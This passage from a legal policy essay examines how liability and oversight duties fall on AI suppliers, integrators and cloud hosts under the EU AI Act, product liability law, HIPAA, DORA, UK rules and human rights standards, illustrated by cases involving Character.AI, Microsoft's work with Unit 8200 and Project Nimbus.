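Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but this would not protect it if it marketed its product for those uses or knowingly accepted them. It could also decline requests unrelated to a specific duty under the Act. The more a component affected the system's risks, the more the integrator could ask about it.

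These limits would protect suppliers from many vague questionnaires, but if one company in the middle of the chain failed to ask, the integrator at the end would learn nothing. CERRE, the think tank that published the proposals, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. It states that these companies are not responsible for the conclusions, though some would presumably benefit from narrower duties.

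A cloud host that sells access to a model per call is fairly clearly a supplier under this rule. Schnurr calls it an "intermediary input supplier", because the integrator often has a contract with the cloud host but not with the model's maker. The host would have to pass on some of what it knows, or get the information from the maker.

A host that only rents out machines has much less to do. It does not put its name on the assistant, modify it or change its purpose, so it does not become a provider. It is unclear whether the host must sign a written agreement. Article 25 covers "services" that a high-risk system uses, which could include rented computing. But the explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes things that the provider incorporates into the system for purposes such as training, testing and integrating a model. That description seems to fit software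 better than rented computing.

Even if the rule applies, the agreement would probably cover security, access records and notice of outages. The host cannot explain why the assistant misjudges jaw pain. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries "that the Act barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal in monitoring risks and sharing information.

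### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponing them were in force by 29 July.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Some systems that reach the market before these dates will have a grace period.

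An integrator can therefore build a recruitment tool today without yet having the duties of a provider of high-risk systems. Waiting until late 2027 to ask a supplier for documents would be unwise, because by then the supplier may have replaced the model or lost interest in the customer.

### Faults that appear only in combination

Allocating duties by control works best when each part can be tested on its own. Schnurr describes a hospital where that condition isn't met. It connects four AI systems from different vendors, each of which works acceptably alone. One estimates a patient's surgical risk, another advises on anaesthetic doses, a third monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, and the last helps allocate beds.

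The vendor of the risk estimator then improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update probably does not count as substantial. But the ward system uses the risk score to set the sensitivity of its alarms, and its own vendor tested it with the old scores. Suppose a patient who used to score 70 out of 100 now scores 55. If the ward system treats anyone below 60 as low-risk, it will wait longer before raising the alarm, even though the patient is no healthier and nobody has changed the ward system.

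The risk estimator's vendor controls the score, the ward system's vendor controls the alarm, and the hospital decided to connect them. It seems reasonable to ask the hospital, or an integrator working for it, to test the combination after each update. That only works if the estimator's vendor announces the update early enough and explains what it changed, which the written agreements could require.

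Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that halting an AI agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. He would require the operator of each site where the agent can be halted to keep the ability to halt it. This duty would extend to firms lower in the chain without making them judge the agent's work every day.

### Defective software

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before an accident, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation afterwards. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

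Under the directive, software is a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, a court can presume it once she shows it is likely. This rule matters a great deal for AI because few patients could explain what went wrong inside a language model.

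A company that makes a defective component can also be liable if the component made the finished product defective. Components include software and "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the continuous supply of traffic data that a car's navigation system may need.

The defences follow control quite closely. A component maker is not liable if the fault came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer, but is not liable for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect. A software maker that still controls updates can remain liable for defects that those updates introduce after the sale.

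A company that sells access to a language model could therefore be a component maker. A host that only rents out chips is in a less certain position. The assistant cannot work without computing power, so a lawyer might call the rental a related service. But the advice to rest until Monday did not come from a faulty chip. The host would be at greater risk of liability if a storage failure had corrupted the patient's record and the assistant had then given wrong advice.

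The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. It does not cover discrimination alone. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool would have to rely on other laws, even though the AI Act treats that tool as high-risk.

### Google and the chatbot company

American courts have considered a similar chain. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued its two founders and Google, where they had worked on conversational AI before starting the company.

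Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that Character Technologies was a separate company and that Google had not designed or run the app. Garcia's lawyers alleged that the model behind the app had begun at Google and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology, including cloud computing power.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the main claims against Google to continue. The judge reasoned that Google could be liable as a component maker, because the complaint plausibly alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. Google could also be liable for aiding and abetting, because the complaint plausibly alleged that it knew of the danger and gave substantial help.

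The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether Google had caused the death. The ruling also doesn't suggest that every cloud host is a component maker, since the alleged history of shared technology and staff set Google apart from a company that only rented out chips. Still, the ruling weakens the idea that a supplier is safe from liability if another company's name is on the app.

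### The American bills of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for "the creators" to be liable for what they build. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that existing law would hold creators liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the model's maker or the business using it should pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

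The proposals in Congress concentrate on the two ends of the supply chain, developers and users. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the "makers and users" of advanced models.

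None of these descriptions mentions hosts or integrators. An integrator that operates an agent for a customer might count as a user, and one that heavily retrains a model might count as a developer, depending on how the final texts define those words. A host that only rents out machines appears to fall outside all three.

Trahan's draft also fits poorly with the idea that responsibility should follow control. Suppose a developer ships an agent that asks a person to approve every payment. An integrator removes that step, and the agent sends $3 million to a fraudster. If the developer were liable despite taking reasonable care, it might have to pay for a decision it neither made nor knew about, unless the bill gave it a defence against such changes. The victim might not mind, since the developer is probably richer, but the integrator would have less reason to keep the approval step.

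### Who ends up paying

A sceptic could accept all the duties described so far and still doubt that they matter, because companies can shift the cost by contract. AWS's standard agreement, for example, includes an indemnity clause in which the customer promises to cover AWS's losses, and a small integrator has little hope of removing it. Cobbe and colleagues describe "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts in which AI providers disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services but keep the right to change or withdraw those services at will.

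EU law limits what these contracts can do. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in data protection cases, the EU's highest court looks at who actually controls the data processing, whatever roles the contract assigns. But someone still has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate. Schnurr argues that a supplier covered by the AI Act's written-agreement rule cannot contract out of it, although the two sides can decide how they will cooperate. The Commission's AI Office may publish model terms, but they would be voluntary, so a large cloud provider could refuse to sign them.

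The Product Liability Directive protects victims more firmly. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and when several companies are liable for the same damage, that person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards a patient €5 million because a defective model made a medical product dangerous, and the integrator has €1 million in assets and no insurance. The patient can collect the whole sum from the model's maker. The maker can then enforce its indemnity against the integrator and recover €1 million, which bankrupts the integrator and leaves the maker to bear the other €4 million.

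So the objection mostly holds for small integrators, but it is mostly wrong about injured patients in Europe. The indemnity also weakens the maker's incentive to fix its model, though some incentive remains because an integrator cannot pay more than it has. The directive allows the maker of a finished product to agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small company that supplied defective software. This protects the small supplier only if the larger company consents, and it does not help a small integrator that buys from a large company.

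Legislators could go further and make an indemnity unenforceable where the loss came from a fault in the supplier's own component. The integrator would still pay for losses caused by its own design, but not for those caused by training data it had never seen. Large suppliers would probably raise their prices, but that might be acceptable if the integrator would otherwise have to insure a supplier that knows much more about the component.

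### One change of purpose under both laws

Suppose a software company sells hospitals an assistant that books appointments. In March 2028 an integrator buys it and rewrites its instructions so that it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Emergency patient triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the rules for that list apply from 2 December 2027. The integrator therefore becomes the provider under the Act and must assess the risks, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before the hospital uses the new version.

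The software company is no longer the provider of that version. It must still hand over its documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the integrator has to do without that help and should probably choose another product.

In April the assistant tells a woman with an aching jaw to wait until Monday, and she suffers lasting heart damage. Under the Product Liability Directive, the integrator probably counts as a manufacturer, because it gave the product a new purpose with new dangers. If the integrator did not meet the safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury, a court can presume that the product was defective. The woman would still have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage, though another presumption might help her do so.

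The integrator might find that the underlying language model routinely underrates women's symptoms. The model's maker could then be liable too, but would probably argue that the fault lay in using a general model for triage without a nurse. The software company could point out that its booking functions worked perfectly. The host would have little liability under either law unless its own machines had corrupted the advice.

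If the integrator had made the same change in March 2027 and the woman had fallen ill that April, she could have brought the same product liability claim. But the high-risk duties would not yet have applied, so the integrator would not have needed a conformity assessment under the AI Act before deploying the assistant.

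## How health and finance law already binds hosts

The cloud host in the triage case would probably pay nothing for the bad advice about jaw pain. If the hospital were American, though, health-privacy law would give the host duties over the woman's records, even those it could not read. Legislators have applied the idea of control one sector at a time. When they decide that a hospital's data or a bank's computer systems are too sensitive to leave to private contracts, they extend part of the sector's rules to its suppliers.

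Under this approach, a cloud company that rents machines to a bakery and a hospital has extra duties only for the hospital's data, so nobody has to decide what every host owes to everyone.

### Carrying a record and keeping it

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information that identifies a patient. It binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, and their "business associates", the firms that handle this information for them. A firm that only transmits the information, as a telephone company does, is a "conduit", not a business associate.

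In October 2016 the US health department published guidance on how HIPAA applies to cloud companies. According to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), a cloud provider is a business associate if a hospital engages it to create, receive, maintain or transmit electronic health records. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* explains that the conduit exception covers only transmission and the temporary storage that goes with it. The exception therefore covers an internet company that holds a message briefly while forwarding it, but not a cloud provider that keeps the message for a year.

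Hospitals and cloud companies had long argued about records that the customer encrypts before storing them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decided that a company hosting such records is a business associate under HIPAA even if it has no key. Hogan Lovells' *New HHS guidance makes clear HIPAA applies in the cloud* calls this kind of hosting "no-view services". Encryption stops the host's staff from reading a record, but the host can still lose or corrupt it, and the hospital needs the record to be complete and available when the patient arrives.

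The Cox copyright dispute depended heavily on what the internet provider knew about its subscribers. Under HIPAA, a host's ignorance of what it stores matters much less, because the duties concern the storage itself, which the host controls whether or not it can read the files.

### A host's duties under HIPAA

The host and its customer must sign a contract that sets out how the host may use and disclose the records. As Hunton explains, the contract must also require the host to protect the records and report any security incident it becomes aware of, though the two sides can agree how often the host reports and in how much detail. They can also divide the security work. Bricker Graydon's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* describes an arrangement in which the customer controls who logs in and the host handles encryption.

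The host's ordinary service terms must be consistent with this contract. For instance, a clause that let the host withhold patients' records during a billing dispute would be hard to defend.

If someone steals readable records, the host must notify its customer, and the hospital must notify the patients. Neither has to give notice if the records were properly encrypted and the thief does not have the key.

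Business associates have also been directly liable for breaking certain HIPAA rules since Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009, according to JD Supra's *HHS Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. The government can therefore penalise a host that breaks those rules, even if the hospital takes no action against it.

### An AI transcription service

Suppose a clinic in Ohio buys a service that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The integrator that sells the service receives the recordings on the clinic's behalf, so it is a business associate and needs a contract with the clinic. It stores the recordings with a cloud host and sends them to a speech model that another company runs. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services* confirms that such subcontractors are business associates too. The integrator therefore needs a contract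 with each of them, but the clinic does not.

The clinic's internet carrier is a conduit. The data-centre owner is harder to classify. The guidance is about cloud providers, and a landlord arguably doesn't maintain the records on servers that a tenant keeps in a locked cage. If the integrator had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on machines it rented, the model's maker would not have received the recordings, so it would have no HIPAA duties for them.

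The contracts also limit what each firm can do with the recordings. If the clinic allows the integrator to use them only for drafting notes, the integrator cannot let the model's seller train on them. If a thief copies readable recordings from the cloud host, the host tells the integrator, the integrator tells the clinic, and the clinic tells its patients.

If a doctor says "15 milligrams", the transcription service writes "50", and the patient takes too much, every firm in the chain could still have followed the privacy rules. HIPAA requires safeguards against unauthorised changes to a record, but nobody tampered with this one. The patient would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical negligence or defective products.

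### The EU's oversight of banks' suppliers

Under European financial law, officials can inspect financial firms' technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for banks since January 2025, is meant to keep financial services secure and running through disruptions. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), as DORA is formally known, cites the risk that a local cyber incident could spread from any of about 22,000 financial firms to the whole financial system. It places particular suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) under direct oversight.

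Each bank, insurer or other financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets combine these registers to identify critical suppliers. They assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, the functions that depend on it, and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier they consider critical can respond in writing before the final decision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

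On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, which appear in ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025). Several do more than one kind of work, so the grouping below by main business is approximate.

| Main business | Companies on the list |
|---|---|
| Carriers | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data-centre owners | Equinix, InterXion |
| Cloud hosts | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
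| Integrators and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and financial data | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, IBM, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

The list covers nearly every kind of intermediary in the AI supply chain, including carriers and landlords that HIPAA might leave out. It includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, though Google and Microsoft develop their own.

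One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each critical supplier. The overseer's teams can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations, and they reassess the supplier's risks every year. If inspectors find that a cloud host keeps the main and backup copies of a payment system in buildings that flood together, the overseer can recommend moving one copy. The host then has 60 days to agree or explain its refusal.

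If the host refuses without a good reason, the overseer can publicize the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would be severe, but regulators would hesitate to issue it, since authorities call a supplier critical partly because banks would struggle to replace it.

The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report what it has done about recommendations, but not merely for rejecting a recommendation. Under the text in Advisera's *Article 35*, the fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with €73 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €2 million a day, or about €365 million in total. That maximum is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, whereas a fine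 under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10%.

In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report that European officials' control over American groups could be limited, even though the list includes some of the groups' EU subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Luxembourg or Ireland may have to rely on engineers at its American parent to change the system that inspectors complain about.

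Regulators have good reason to look at suppliers. Outside suppliers caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. It is too early to say whether the new oversight is reducing that share.

### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar system and has designated nine companies under it. The rules came into force in January 2025, but the first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect only on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These five mostly supply software, data or payment services to financial firms.

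The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and two other financial regulators. It can designate a supplier only if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The Treasury expects the list of designated suppliers to stay short. Unlike the EU's list, it includes no telephone companies, data-centre landlords or general integrators.

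British regulators can make and enforce binding rules for critical suppliers, whereas a European overseer mainly recommends changes. Suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervision, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

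Banks remain responsible under both systems. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that banks must still check their suppliers and plan for failures. A bank could not excuse an outage by saying that the government supervised Amazon.

AI developers may be the next companies designated under the UK's critical third parties (CTP) regime. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, broadly the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). In January 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the first four designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, suggested that the government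 might one day need to consider designating specific AI firms (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026).

### When the host runs out of money

A host can go bankrupt, and its lenders may then influence whether the machines stay on. Wee (2026), in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, points out that hospitals and banks often have no contract with these lenders. For example, a hospital may buy an X-ray tool from an AI supplier that rents from a cloud provider. The cloud provider may lease its data centre from a separate company that borrowed the money to build it.

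One such company, Beignet Investor, issued $27.3 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Louisiana that Meta agreed to lease. Meta may have to make a capped payment to the investors if the leases end and the property has lost too much value. These terms help protect the investors but do not establish whether a service running there could continue or move elsewhere.

Wee describes two earlier failures in which services continued. UKCloud, which served British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. By February 2023 the customers had moved to other suppliers, reportedly without unexpected disruption. When the American data-centre company Cyxtera entered bankruptcy in 2023, some of its existing lenders committed up to $200 million to fund operations, and Cyxtera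 reported that its platform was running normally.

In both cases someone was willing to pay, but we can't infer from two cases that ended well how often the money would be missing. Wee calls the possible shortfall a "continuity-funding gap", the difference between what it costs to keep, move or safely close a service and the money that can lawfully be spent on this in time. Suppose a failed host costs $3 million a month to run and a bank needs four months to move its fraud-detection system. If the administrators have only $5 million to spend, the gap is $7 million.

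Moving an AI service can also be harder than moving ordinary files. The bank may recover all its transaction data but lose the model it used to detect fraud, because the supplier owned it. It would then have to license a replacement and test it before relying on it.

The EU Data Act requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching, and DORA requires financial firms to have tested exit plans for technology services. These rules help, but a four-month exit plan does not work if the host closes in six weeks. A regulator could require critical hosts to set aside enough money for an orderly exit. Customers would probably pay somewhat more, but they would depend less on a government rescue.

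### A reliable system can still be wrong

HIPAA protects the confidentiality of health records, and its security rules also help keep them intact and available. The financial rules protect the security and continuity of services. None of these rules requires a host to check whether an AI system's decisions are correct or lawful.

If a bank uses a model on a rented cloud to decide who gets a mortgage, and the model unfairly rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, a DORA inspector could examine the host's backups, security and recovery plans and find nothing wrong. A reliable host would keep the model running, and the unfair rejections would continue. The British Treasury described a related limit when it told Parliament that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services.

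This limit on what hosts must do is sensible because the bank and its integrator are better placed to test the model, and the EU's AI Act gives them most of that work. A host that has passed an inspection may still be running an AI system that is unsafe for customers.

### Extending the model to policing and defence

Rules for police use of AI would need a different aim from HIPAA and DORA. If a cloud host ran a facial recognition system for a police force, rules copied from those laws would keep the photographs secure and the system running through a power cut, but they would not help a man whom officers arrested because the software mistook him for someone else. To protect him, legislators would have to decide which uses are lawful and how often the system may be wrong, and require evidence that it meets that standard. The integrator and the police would have to do most of the testing.

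The regulator would also have to be independent of the customer. Financial regulators are separate from the banks and can order them to stop using a supplier. Police forces and armies are part of the state, and a ministry that supervised its own suppliers would have little reason to stop a system it wanted. An outside inspector would need security clearance to examine the system and legal power to make the police or army switch it off.

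Secrecy makes some of these methods hard to copy for police and military AI. DORA's authorities find critical suppliers by combining banks' registers, and a similar register of police AI could be largely public. A register of military AI would have to be restricted to cleared officials, because publishing it might show an enemy which data centres to attack. HIPAA relies on telling patients when someone has stolen their records, but police cannot tell a suspect about a fault in covert surveillance while the operation continues. The notice could go to a judge first and to the suspect later.

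The EU could not easily make these changes by amending DORA, because the regulation leaves public security, defence and national security to member states. National parliaments would probably have to act. Where they have not acted, the main limits on a military supplier may be those in its contract.

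## The view that intermediaries should refuse to support serious abuses

Human rights groups want suppliers to refuse to help with grave abuses, such as torture, persecution or mass surveillance of civilians, even when the customer is a government and its law allows the work. Neutral carriage gives little protection to people the state is abusing, especially if they cannot vote in that country.

After the Cisco ruling, foreign victims can rarely sue an American supplier for helping their persecutors. Supporters of this view therefore rely heavily on standards that companies have accepted voluntarily.

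### Causing, contributing and being linked

The best-known standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not a treaty and create no new right to sue, but many large companies, including Microsoft, say they follow them. The Principles cover businesses of every size, in every country. Under them, if local law prevents a company from fully respecting human rights, the company should come as close as it can.

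A company's responsibilities depend on its part in the harm. Suppose police use facial recognition to find and arrest peaceful protesters, some of whom later gather outside the data centre that runs the software.

| The host's involvement | Example | What it should do | Should it help repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own guards beat the protesters | Stop | Yes |
| Contributing | Its engineers adapt the software to pick out protesters | Stop its own part, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
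| Directly linked | The police run the software on ordinary rented machines, without special help | Seek to prevent or reduce the harm, using any influence it has over the police | Not required, though it may |

It is usually hard to decide whether a cloud host has contributed to an abuse or is only linked to it. The UN counts omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. If the host learned about the arrests and then sold the police more capacity, it would struggle to argue that it had not contributed. In a paper for technology companies, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the UN adds that a company can contribute to a harm that someone else commits with its product, and advises companies to examine how they design, promote, sell and license their technology.

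These standards are moral and professional, but they overlap with criminal law. According to the UN's commentary, the usual international test for aiding a crime is knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. A supplier could meet that test without wanting the crime to happen, whereas Cox escaped copyright liability because it had not intended its subscribers to infringe.

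### Using influence before leaving

Under the principles, a company that sees signs of abuse should use its "leverage", its ability to change the customer's behaviour, before dropping the customer. The host could tell the police that it will switch off face searches unless a judge approves each one. If the police ignored it, the host could try to increase its leverage, for example by persuading other hosts to set the same condition.

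If that failed too, the host should consider ending the relationship, after assessing how this would affect other people's rights. For example, someone could die if the closed account also runs the emergency telephone line.

A company may have more reason to stay if the relationship is "crucial", meaning it provides something essential to the company's business that has no reasonable alternative. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see an improvement. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse, and it should accept the damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

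This approach sets no deadline, so a host that earns millions from a customer can say for years that it is still trying to persuade the customer. The host could make the promise more credible by deciding in advance what must change and by when.

A company usually has the most influence over a customer before they sign a contract. The UN therefore wants companies to check for human rights risks while drafting contracts, and to check again when circumstances change, such as when a war begins. A company with too many customers to examine can start with the most dangerous ones. For example, a cloud host should look closely at an intelligence agency that operates in occupied territory, but need not investigate every small shop.

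The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has applied similar ideas to AI. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* offers recommendations and examples for the whole supply chain, and expressly includes cloud and compute providers. The law firm Freshfields lists these providers among the suppliers of AI inputs, alongside hardware manufacturers, data providers and investors.

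The guidance uses the OECD's six due diligence steps. A company adopts a policy, identifies harms, stops or reduces them, tracks the results, reports on them and helps repair damage where appropriate. Because these steps apply to any business, a compute host can't reasonably say that human rights checks are only for model makers.

Businesses still have a lot of freedom to decide what to check because, as Freshfields explains, they set priorities according to their own circumstances. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the final text did not identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

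### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had to apply these ideas to a military customer in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call published an investigation into Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit similar to America's National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

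The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate, customised area of Azure for the unit, and one internal document described daily contact between them. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

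By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military said that it followed international law and that its agreements with suppliers were legally supervised. After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it and had never done so.

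Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. On 15 August it opened a new review directed by the law firm Covington & Burling.

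In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. He said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

### The evidence in Microsoft's own records

The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody at the company opened the ministry's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands. A storage bill can show that a customer has uploaded a very large archive, and an engineer's emails may show what the archive is for.

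Still, Microsoft apparently needed outsiders to tell it what to look for. The review in May had also examined company documents but found no breach of the terms of service. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. A host that promises not to read its customers' data will have to learn some things from journalists and whistle-blowers, unless it asks harder questions before it sells the service.

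### What Microsoft kept supplying

The suspension covered only specified subscriptions. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry remained a customer for software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an Associated Press report in the Manila Bulletin (2025). Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them. Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources in a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

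In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

Microsoft finished its inquiry on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company promised five improvements:

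- stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries
- periodic reviews of its policies, and of how they apply when a project or the political situation changes
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
- better ways for staff to report concerns, including anonymously

Clearances matter because headquarters cannot properly judge whether to serve a customer if a clearance forbids employees to tell it what that customer is doing. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about Unit 8200. According to their sources, the inquiry examined how some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli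 military. Several had served in the unit or were still its reservists.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave, and several other managers reportedly left too. The summary does not mention the departures.

On 7 December, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent Microsoft a second warning, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The groups argued that what Microsoft still supplies probably contributes substantially to Israeli violations of international law.

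What Microsoft owes depends partly on whether it contributed to the harm. Microsoft says it had a standard commercial relationship with a customer and acted once it found evidence of forbidden surveillance. On that account, it seems to have been directly linked to the harm without contributing to it. If its engineers helped design the archive while knowing or strongly suspecting what it would hold, they contributed, and Microsoft should help repair the damage. Microsoft's summary does not settle which description is right. None of its five improvements offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded.

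### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have reportedly given up the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for an initial seven years. In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian described the contract's terms from leaked Finance Ministry documents, which included a final version of the contract. The Wire republished their investigation.

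According to these documents, neither company may restrict Israel's use of its services, even if that use breaches the company's own rules. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. AWS's standard contract does not give customers this protection.

Israeli officials wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to withdraw. Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to agree. If so, a host that insists on keeping its human rights terms can lose business to one that doesn't.

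The contract also reportedly covers cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would send Israel a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country. Italy's code is 39, so an Italian order would trigger a payment of 3,900 shekels. If the order prevented even this hint, the company would pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

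Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations and said it cannot see its customers' workloads. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties. Neither company said whether it had ever used the code. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it compels companies to break the law, and that the agreements were confidential.

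Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It has also said the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an Israeli government document under which only an "adjusted" version of the suppliers' terms applies.

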